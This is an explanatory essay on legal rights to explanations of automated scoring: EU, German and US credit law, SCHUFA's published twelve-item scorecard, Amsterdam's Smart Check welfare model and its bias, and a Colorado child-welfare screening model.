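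A company must enable the person to understand which of their data it used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Just handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail doesn't meet this duty, and a complicated model doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation. The bank with the four-item scorecard could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with full points for enquiries. It could equally tell her that she would have got it with older accounts, which she can do nothing about today. The judgment leaves open which possible changes a company should mention and whether the person must be able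 to make them. A bank can also calculate such changes for a black box, so it would not need to switch to an interpretable model to give this kind of explanation.

Richard de la Tour had recommended a stricter test, under which the person should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judges did not include this test in their answer, but they did require the company to describe the principles it had "actually applied" and to explain why the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result. These requirements match Babic and Cohen's view that an explanation should give the reasons that produced a decision, although the judges reached them by interpreting the GDPR.

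The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive. The judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled that the company had not told her enough. Within weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

### Whether a simple formula would be enough

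The judges held that handing over a "complex" formula was not enough, and they did not have to decide whether a simple one would be. Part of the reasoning favours a lender with a short scorecard. Richard de la Tour thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms because people without technical expertise can't understand them, but that reason does not apply to a scorecard with four lines of points. The Vienna expert wanted CK to have the formula so that she could check the result, while the judges wanted her to have an explanation she could understand. A short enough scorecard might serve both purposes on one page.

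Other parts of the ruling weigh against accepting a rule by itself as an explanation. The judges also rejected a detailed description of all the steps, which could include a description of a decision tree's path. The press release, which does not bind the court, omits the word "complex" and says that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough. The judges assessed an explanation by whether it helps the person contest the decision. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, seeing the exact rule made people less likely to challenge wrongful refusals. A court that took this purpose seriously could reasonably find even a short rule a poor explanation by itself.

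A blank scorecard would probably fail the test, since it does not show the applicant which of her data the bank used or the values it had for them. The bank would have a good chance of passing if it gave her a scorecard with her entries, her points and the pass mark, plus a sentence or two about what would have changed the result. But the explanation would then be something the bank had written, not the model itself.

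### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

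An applicant may therefore never see the scorecard, even if she wins, but the ruling guarantees that someone other than the company decides whether to disclose it. A scorecard's owner may even have a stronger argument for secrecy than the owner of a neural network, because a readable model is easy to copy.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided in June 2026 that the macroeconomic statistics a credit bureau uses to calculate a score are not, on their own, personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). A lower court had ordered the bureau to disclose them. People can thus have a right to see their own entries without a right to see the general statistics used with those entries to calculate a score.

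### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR's right to information about a model's logic applies only when there is an automated decision. Credit bureaus used to argue that they make none, because they only supply a score and the lender decides what to do with it. If that were right, an applicant might not get an explanation. The lender would owe her one but might not know the bureau's formula, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it.

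The CJEU closed much of this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the case summary *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer could not get credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked about the logic behind it. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender makes a decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

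Such decisions are lawful only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. The same rule applies when the model is one anyone can read, such as a four-line scorecard. The campaign group noyb reports that Austria's data protection authority applied the ruling to the credit bureau KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to turn away a customer automatically, without telling them about the scoring.

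The phrase "draws strongly" is also open to dispute. If an employee considers the score alongside an applicant's income and circumstances, the score may not count as the decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) requires a person who wants to know the logic of a score to show that an automated decision took place and had a legal or similarly serious effect. The court rejected the view that possible harm is enough. Someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a mortgage may therefore have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

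### Germany's rules on scoring since November 2026

Germany has responded with a law specifically about scores, which adds section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, contains the section and the reasons for it. Parliament passed the law on 17 April 2026, and the section took effect on 20 November.

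Section 37a allows companies, on certain conditions, to make automated decisions using either a score that predicts a person's behaviour to help decide about a contract, or a credit bureau's estimate of the person's ability and willingness to pay. Neither score may use the person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts. A scorecard with a line for the applicant's postcode would break this rule even if it were easy to read. The company must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data it uses are relevant to the prediction.

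Anyone who asks must receive, normally within a month and in clear and simple language:

- the personal data and criteria that the company used
- the relative weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- what the particular score indicates
- the scores the company has produced and who received them

The duty applies to whoever produces the score, and the wording does not require the person to have been refused first. In this respect it goes further than the Austrian court's interpretation of the GDPR.

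This list is more specific than the CJEU's, and a bureau with a points-based score could supply much of it by copying from the scorecard. But the section does not specify how to measure a criterion's weight, or whether the weights should be those for people in general or for the person asking. In the four-item example, payment history carries the most points, up to 200, so a company could truthfully report that it has the greatest weight in the scorecard. Yet the main reason for the applicant's refusal was account age or enquiries, so that answer could satisfy the wording of the law and still lead her to work on the wrong thing.

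The committee's advice on the third item is also odd. It suggests that a company could explain what a person's score indicates by giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. The coefficient describes the scoring system as a whole, and few borrowers would know what to do with it. The committee's other suggestion, to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, seems more helpful.

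People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. The committee says this right applies against the company that made the decision. A borrower may therefore have to get the explanation from a credit bureau and take the complaint to a bank. The committee estimates that companies will handle about 20,000 challenges a year and spend 15 minutes on each, including obtaining data and writing a reply. Fifteen minutes may be enough to correct a wrong entry, but it is not long to consider whether the scorecard suits an unusual applicant.

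In May 2026 members of the German parliament asked the government whether it saw shortcomings in the transparency of algorithmic credit scoring. In its answer, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government pointed to the new section and to existing rights to correct and delete data, but did not say whether it saw any shortcomings. It also had no information on how many credit bureau entries are wrong.

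The same law contains a weaker duty for lenders. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), as published in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), requires a lender to tell a consumer when it has used automated processing of personal data to personalise a loan offer. A borrower can learn from a line in the standard form that a computer helped to set the price, but not why the price is high.

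### Specific reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those to be the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. In that notice, it can either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

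Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The invented bank therefore could not write only that its applicant scored 360 and needed 400, even though that is why it refused her. Sending her the whole scorecard might not be enough either, because the lender has to identify the principal reasons and the scorecard does not rank them.

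A lender must also give its real reasons for refusing a loan. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the example of a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car. If the car's age was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain the connection. American law requires the reasons to be accurate, but it requires much less than the CJEU does to help the applicant understand them, so a notice can comply without giving the applicant any idea of what to change.

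The CFPB has also published two circulars about complex models. The 2022 circular says a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by saying its algorithm is too complicated to explain. The 2023 circular says a lender cannot tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is probably too general.

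Circulars explain how the bureau interprets the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the law. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, and does not depend on either circular. These apply to both neural networks and scorecards.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

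Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems and that seriously affect someone. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. The affected person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and of the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

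Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of more than the model. If a benefits officer opens an investigation after seeing a high score, a complete copy of the scorecard would not tell the person being investigated how much the officer relied on the score. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it matters most for decisions that are not automated enough for the GDPR's right to apply. The Act also does not treat rules written entirely by people as AI, so Article 86 may not cover a points system that officials drew up by hand, even though it might cover one that a computer learned from records.

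Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, the delay would last until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but the article protects only people affected by high-risk systems, so the delay could leave them with a right they cannot yet use.

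### Where an interpretable model helps

| Law | Who has the right | What they must receive | Is a copy of the model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted by the CJEU | People seriously affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | No if it is complex; undecided if it is simple |
| Section 37a (Germany) | People with a score that the section covers | Data, criteria, main weights, what the score indicates, and recipients | No |
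| Regulation B (United States) | People whom a lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons | No, because the lender must identify them |
| Article 86 (EU) | People seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

An interpretable model still makes several of these duties easier to meet. A lender with a scorecard can state the principles it applied and work out by subtraction what would have changed the result. A lender with a black-box model needs a separate method to explain it, and evidence that the method is accurate.

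Authorities and courts that have to examine a trade secret may benefit most from a scorecard, because an official can recalculate its result by hand. But the calculation would show only that the scorecard could have produced the refusal. To find out whether the company used the scorecard, the official might need to see how the company scored other people, as the expert in CK's case recommended.

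## A credit score built to be understood: SCHUFA since March 2026

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves. It is a scorecard with twelve items, and SCHUFA has published the points. According to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), the company holds data on about 68 million people, and about 11,000 companies can request it. A poor rating can keep someone from getting a loan, a phone contract or a flat. The reactions since the launch give some evidence of what people do with a readable model when they have something at stake.

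### The scores that SCHUFA is replacing

Before the redesign, SCHUFA calculated well over 50 different scores, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. Six were for whole industries, such as banking and mail order, and others were for particular transactions or individual companies. BBVA, a bank that uses the score, says in *The new SCHUFA score* that SCHUFA reduced about 250 data points to twelve criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the earlier number of criteria at about 100. The two figures may refer to different things, since one criterion can combine several pieces of data.

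Consumers usually saw none of these scores. From 2006, SCHUFA instead showed them a "basic score", a weighted average. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, admitted that this score "does not actually play a role" in decisions. Someone who asked for their score after a refusal therefore got a number that had not contributed to the decision.

SCHUFA described the industry scores only in general terms. It says, for example, that the number, type and duration of a person's payment defaults "can be included". According to heise online, when people wanted to know how a new contract would affect their rating, the company could only say that it depended on the individual case.

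### What SCHUFA simplified

SCHUFA began the redesign in 2022. The heise online account comes from a briefing held before the model was final, so it describes what the company intended. The published scorecard mostly matches that account.

SCHUFA kept logistic regression, and Birkholz ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. The main change was to remove interactions between factors. Applying for a credit card at a new bank used to involve six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest one and the number of bank contracts. Andre Muhle, who runs the decision strategies department, said each factor was statistically significant but the combination was complex. He wanted to keep at most two or three.

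Muhle also wanted the risk to move in only one direction as a factor increased. In SCHUFA's data, the number of bank contracts made little difference up to five, but a sixth increased the risk. Someone with a few contracts would struggle to guess how another would affect their risk. Loans taken out in the previous year were easier to explain, because almost 90% of consumers had none and the risk rose with each new loan. SCHUFA dropped some other factors that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards.

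These choices seem to have made the score less accurate than it could have been. Muhle said that updating the model for changes in the market would have significantly improved its ability to separate people who default from people who pay. Dropping the awkward factors cancelled out that improvement, so the new score is about as good at this as the old one. A complicated score built from the same new data would presumably have done better. This is evidence against Rudin's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in high-stakes settings, but heise online gives no figures, and a different method of building a short scorecard might have lost less accuracy.

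### Twelve criteria and one person's points

SCHUFA calls the result "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". The points for the twelve criteria add up to a score between 100 and 999, and the consumer and the company see the same number.

In this example, a woman has paid every bill on time. She has had the same current account, with an overdraft facility, for ten years, the same credit card for five, and the same address for a little over ten. She then moves to another city and switches banks. The new bank opens an account and a card for her within the same 28 days, and she closes the old ones. The table shows her points just before and just after these changes. The points come from SCHUFA's descriptions of the criteria, except those for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms, which Jäger took from SCHUFA's website on 19 March.

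| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years, then new | 49 | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Five years, then new | 59 | 0 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Ten years, then new | 63 | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 | 36 |
| Enquiries and openings for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None, then one | 117 | 82 |
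| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No instalment loan | 9 | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 833 | 627 |

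Her score falls by 206 points, although she earns the same and has never missed a payment. She can find the reasons by subtraction: she lost 63 points for the address, 59 for the card, 49 for the account and 35 for the new opening. Her own earlier score is the baseline, so nobody has to choose one for her.

The move alone would have reduced her score to 770. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, says the top rating class starts at 776. According to SCHUFA, she would get six points for her new address after seven months, which would return her to the top class if nothing else changed.

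To predict this, she would have to read SCHUFA's rules on storing data as well as the points table. The age of her oldest account depends on what SCHUFA still has on file, and SCHUFA deletes trouble-free accounts and cards as soon as the bank reports that they have ended. If she had kept the old account and card, her score after the move would have been 735 instead of 627.

Her score also depends on events outside her control, such as a company's decision to check her credit. SCHUFA gives 71 points for two enquiries from outside banking and 40 for three, so she would lose another 31 if her new phone company checked. Even if they pay every invoice, someone checked by four online shops in a year loses all 99 points for this criterion, which is more than the 94 points for living at one address for 20 years.

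Having no credit card or bank account can also earn more points than having a new one. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, none to people whose first card is less than six months old, and 23 once the card is a year old. It gives 18 points for having no bank contract and 12 for having one that is a year old. SCHUFA's reason is that someone without an account can't overdraw it. That is easy to follow, but a consumer who had only heard that older accounts earn more points would not expect to lose points by opening one.

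SCHUFA chose points instead of percentages to make the score clearer. Points are easier to add up, but the woman cannot tell from a score of 627 how likely she is to miss a payment.

People with the worst or thinnest records may get no score. If someone has an unpaid default, SCHUFA reports it to companies and calculates no score. It also gives no score to people it has known for less than six months who have no bank contract. Someone with a settled default gets 100 points instead of 264, rising to 152 after two years, and SCHUFA stores the default for three years. An enquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for a year, but the published points for payment defaults include no figure for this.

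### Complaints about unexplained changes

In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, an analysis of cases from its members' advice centres between March and May. It describes people whose ratings fell although their finances and behaviour had not changed. A man in Hesse said the old system had upgraded him one day and the new one had sharply downgraded him the next. Another man, who had more than €300,000 available and no debts, felt harmed by a score of 695.

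The advice centres selected particularly striking problems and described them in detail. These cases do not show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population, as vzbv itself warns. People who read their points and were satisfied had no reason to contact an advice centre.

The published points can address some of these complaints. The man with €300,000 could see from the twelve criteria that savings do not count, and work out where he lost 304 points. A consumer in Saxony complained on 18 March, the day after the launch, that people could not tell how to improve their scores. The points show how, although some improvements take years.

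The same consumer also wanted to know which factors had reduced a rating from "excellent" to "acceptable". The new scorecard cannot show this, because the question compares the new score with the old one, which had different inputs and no published points to subtract. SCHUFA told people not to compare the two directly. That was probably correct, but it left people who had just lost a good rating without an explanation.

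Some people asked SCHUFA and got little help. One received a general explanation that ignored his specific questions, and another said a letter he sent in early April was still unanswered in May. A third asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct. If these accounts are accurate, SCHUFA had an exact calculation for each person but did not go through it with them. A printed scorecard does not help people much if they cannot match it to their own file and get only standard replies from staff.

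One man complained that he wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he supplied an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where the existing entry came from. The scorecard showed how much the entry could affect his score, but he still had to prove that the entry was wrong.

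### Disagreement with the criteria

Other people apparently understood the scorecard and rejected it. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another, in Hamburg, correctly noted that full points for a credit card require keeping it for 15 years, and objected that this benefited only the banks. Publishing the points could not resolve his complaint and probably contributed to it.

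SCHUFA replies to such objections mainly with statistics. It says that people who have lived at their address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. The criterion depends only on how long someone has lived at an address, so the German law against using addresses in scores does not obviously apply. SCHUFA gives only the correlation for this criterion, but for property loans it also gives a reason, saying that banks check these borrowers especially carefully and that most have stable finances.

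Several people objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank or supplier. SCHUFA has reduced this effect by counting several account and card enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing offers does not lower the score repeatedly. It also says that enquiries now make up about 20% of the score, compared with 40% in the old bank score. The new figure matches the published points, in which the two enquiry criteria account for 216 of 999. Neither change helps someone who closes their oldest account. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch contracts, but data protection rules on keeping information after a contract ends make this harder.

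A consumer in Baden-Württemberg complained that the score rewards people for living on credit. He is partly right. Someone who has never had a credit card, an instalment loan or a property loan can reach at most 877 points, because the other 122 come only from credit products. But 877 is well inside the top class, so he could get an excellent rating without borrowing.

The complaint that the score is unfair to young people is harder to dismiss. A 22-year-old who has had an account for four years, has no credit card and has just moved scores 737, even with the best possible entries on everything else that does not require a loan. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion and that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent". Both statements can be true, but the score rewards having held a credit card for 15 years, which a 22-year-old cannot have done. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's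 *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that the consumer advice centre considers the complaint only partly justified.

Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan contracts around the score. The woman in the example might keep paying fees on an old account to protect her points.

### What the Verivox survey measured

The comparison website Verivox published a survey on SCHUFA scoring when the new score launched. Only about one respondent in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA calculates creditworthiness (Fiedler, 2026, *SCHUFA-Score*). On average, respondents misjudged more than half of the statements. Many thought that a high income or savings would improve the score, and few knew that a property loan could. Most had never looked up their score.

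The survey does not test the new scorecard. Fiedler's article appeared on 18 March, one day after the launch, so most or all respondents must have answered before they could use the new score. The article does not give the fieldwork dates, number of respondents or question wording. It also reports what people already believed, whereas people can look up the scorecard instead of having to remember it.

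One of the mistakes Fiedler lists, the belief that having several current accounts is unproblematic, may no longer be a mistake. The number of accounts is not among the twelve criteria on the new scorecard, so holding several old accounts does not lower the score, although opening another does.

A fair test would give people their own file and the points, then ask them questions with right answers, as Cheng and colleagues did with a model for university admissions. It could ask how many points they would lose by moving house, or which entry they should check first. The survey suggests that publishing the points will not be enough by itself, because people who have never looked up their score are unlikely to study the rules behind it.

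### How companies use the score

Someone who knows every point in their score and accepts every criterion may still not know why a bank refused them, because many companies don't use the new score yet. SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores now use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. Jäger reported the same 25% in April, so the figure probably dates from around the launch. Because so few of the largest customers had switched, the share of credit checks that used the new score may have been well below a quarter. SCHUFA expects about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026.

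The transition period lasts until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need approval from their supervisors to change scores. Until then, a consumer may calculate one score while the bank uses another. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticises the new system because it leaves unclear which score a company uses and how that score was produced. Customers of companies that have not switched face a problem similar to the old one with the basic score.

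Even where the bank uses the new score, the scorecard does not show the bank's cut-off. Jäger points out that banks may also apply their own criteria and check income and spending. The adviser may therefore know what the bank requires when the customer does not, although SCHUFA says the two can now talk "on an equal footing" because they see the same number. vzbv wants any company that refuses a contract to state the score, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision.

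In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA offers other models besides the new score. Hesse says that these include a separate mortgage score and that some are more complex than the twelve-item scorecard. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), in the trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, argues that these special scores undermine the promise of transparency. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism and that companies can get additional credit data on request.

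Before the launch, SCHUFA described its aim as "One score for all", with an exception only for very individual models. A mortgage score that many lenders could use would not obviously fit that exception. If a bank used such a score to refuse the woman in the example a mortgage, her 833 points would not explain the refusal.

Courts and legislators have put more pressure on SCHUFA to explain its scores. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that in October the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's disclosures back to the court in Dresden. Section 37a now also requires the company to reveal what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026), but anyone could already look this up for the new score. In June vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover all external credit scores, which matters most to people whose bank still uses a score other than SCHUFA's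 new one.

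## Interpretable models in public services

SCHUFA publishes its points, so people can look up how their score was calculated. Public authorities have also used models that a person could read line by line, for example to decide which welfare applications to investigate or which reports of child abuse to follow up. In the two best-documented cases, the authorities intended the explanation of how the model worked for their own staff, and there is little sign that they shared it with the people who were scored.

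### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, which may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to do the initial check in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

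That same year, news broke that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better and chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with one learned curve per input.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents through a public records request. The model had 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The inputs included the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and whether she had applied for or received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background.

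For any application, the city could have listed how much each of the 15 inputs raised or lowered the score. Journalists who had the model used it to score an invented applicant. But even an exact list would have had two weaknesses as an explanation.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had decided what counted as "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. An input could therefore raise an applicant's score because it was associated with real errors, or because earlier staff had been suspicious of people like the applicant.

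The second weakness is that the total score is easy to misread as a probability. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.6 may look like a 60% chance that something is wrong, but the chance was probably much lower for an ordinary applicant, who could have misunderstood the result even after checking every addition.

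### Bias in the first model

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using Lighthouse Reports' figures for this first model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
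| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The last row suggests the opposite, since a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

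Equalising one row can make another less equal. The second row is the first multiplied by the last. The model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and a third of those flags were wrong, so 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged. One way to bring this down to 13.7% is to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants. But if the model drops the weakest cases first, a smaller share of its remaining flags on non-Dutch people will be wrong, and the gap in the last row will grow. That gap grew substantially after the city corrected the model.

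The correction, called reweighting, changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

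### The pilot and its end

The city then piloted the corrected model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, although the city says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model in the pilot |
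|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag.

Accounts of the model's general performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing the right cases to investigate. But openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's own account of the project, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags. The two may have used different comparisons. The model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. The city's account agrees that the evaluation could not rule out discrimination.

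Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had also found to be biased.

### Reading the model and testing its results

The city found the bias by comparing the model's flags with what experts later concluded for each group. Nationality and sex were not among the 15 inputs, so the model's curves could not show how it treated women or non-Dutch people.

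Reading the model did not explain the reversal either. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing the model and the outcome data, and still found the reversal hard to explain. The organization suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why so many of them were Dutch. Comparing the curves before and after the correction could show which inputs had gained or lost influence and how the scores had changed as a result, but whether a flag is wrong also depends on who applies and what their circumstances are.

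This bears out Leblanc's warning that a readable formula does not show whether a model is fair. Yet Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French family-benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Without such tests, they could have missed this kind of bias even in a four-line scorecard.

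Amsterdam deserves credit for running such tests and letting journalists repeat them. But the journalists' figures depend on the city, which ran their tests on its own computers for privacy reasons. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### What caseworkers and applicants learned

The city described Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for the system, the algorithm makes "transparent and explainable" which data led to a flag. The entry also lists the steps after a flag:

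1. An enforcement employee checks whether the application really needs investigating.
2. If it does, a second employee investigates and gives an opinion.
3. A third employee, from another department, decides on the application.

Staff received training in how to use the model's information, and instructions meant to stop them trusting it too much, so the explanation was for staff. The entry does not mention telling applicants that a model had scored them, listing the inputs that counted in their case or giving them a way to dispute a flag.

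A resident who found the entry would have learned little about her own application. The entry names broad categories, such as "information about assets" and "information about home address", so she could not tell that the number of addresses on file mattered. It also lists advantages that the pilot put in doubt, including more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations. The city left these in when it last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the system's end date.

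The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* makes a stronger claim, that the system often flagged people without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. This is consistent with the register entry. However, a caseworker may sometimes have told an applicant why her file looked odd, and no public description of the system would record that.

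### Why a flag may never need explaining

Dutch law gave the city little reason to tell applicants more. In a Dutch law journal article, *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out that many specific duties in administrative law apply only to formal decisions. Using an algorithm is not a formal decision, and Smart Check only helped to prepare one. General principles, such as the duty to give reasons, apply more widely, but they argue that these are too vague to determine what an authority must say about a model.

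Suppose the model flags an applicant and an investigator finds savings she did not declare. The city can truthfully cite the savings in its refusal letter without mentioning the model. If the investigator instead finds nothing and the city grants the benefit, it has no refusal to explain, even though she had to hand over her bank statements and perhaps let an official into her home. The people with the best reason to complain about a flag may therefore be the least likely to get an explanation of it.

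The three human steps have a similar effect. The city could correctly say that there was "no automated decision-making", and the European right to information about a model's logic applies only to automated decisions. People may well make better decisions than the model alone, but their involvement can remove the duty to explain what the model did.

Meuwese and colleagues also doubt that the model was very explainable. They call it partly a black box because complicated statistics determine the score for each characteristic. They argue that the city could justify a flag only in statistical terms, which can be hard even for experts to understand, let alone for a resident who wants to contest the flag. They ask why the city did not consider simpler, rule-based models.

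The article seems too harsh about the calculation. Once the city had trained the model, its curves were fixed, and an official could have told an applicant exactly how much her three addresses added to her score. But the article is right that the model doesn't explain why three addresses should count against her, beyond the fact that similar files had more often been labeled "investigation-worthy".

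An applicant would probably get more from a different kind of reason, such as "we have two current addresses for you, so please show us which is right", which she could answer in a day. The model could not supply that reason because it measured how closely her file resembled earlier ones, not whether it contained a particular mistake. A contrastive explanation would help even less, since she cannot undo an earlier benefit claim and nobody would advise her to change her assets to avoid suspicion.

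### Child-welfare screening in Colorado

Amsterdam's model was short, but a model with an equally simple form can have hundreds of inputs and be hard for the staff who use it to understand. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) describes a year's work with the child-protection department of a Colorado county. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of screeners usually has five to ten minutes to decide whether to investigate. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years if the department investigates.

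The model is a LASSO regression, a linear model whose training method sets many weights to zero. It adds up contributions as a scorecard does, but it had 461 inputs, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court cases.

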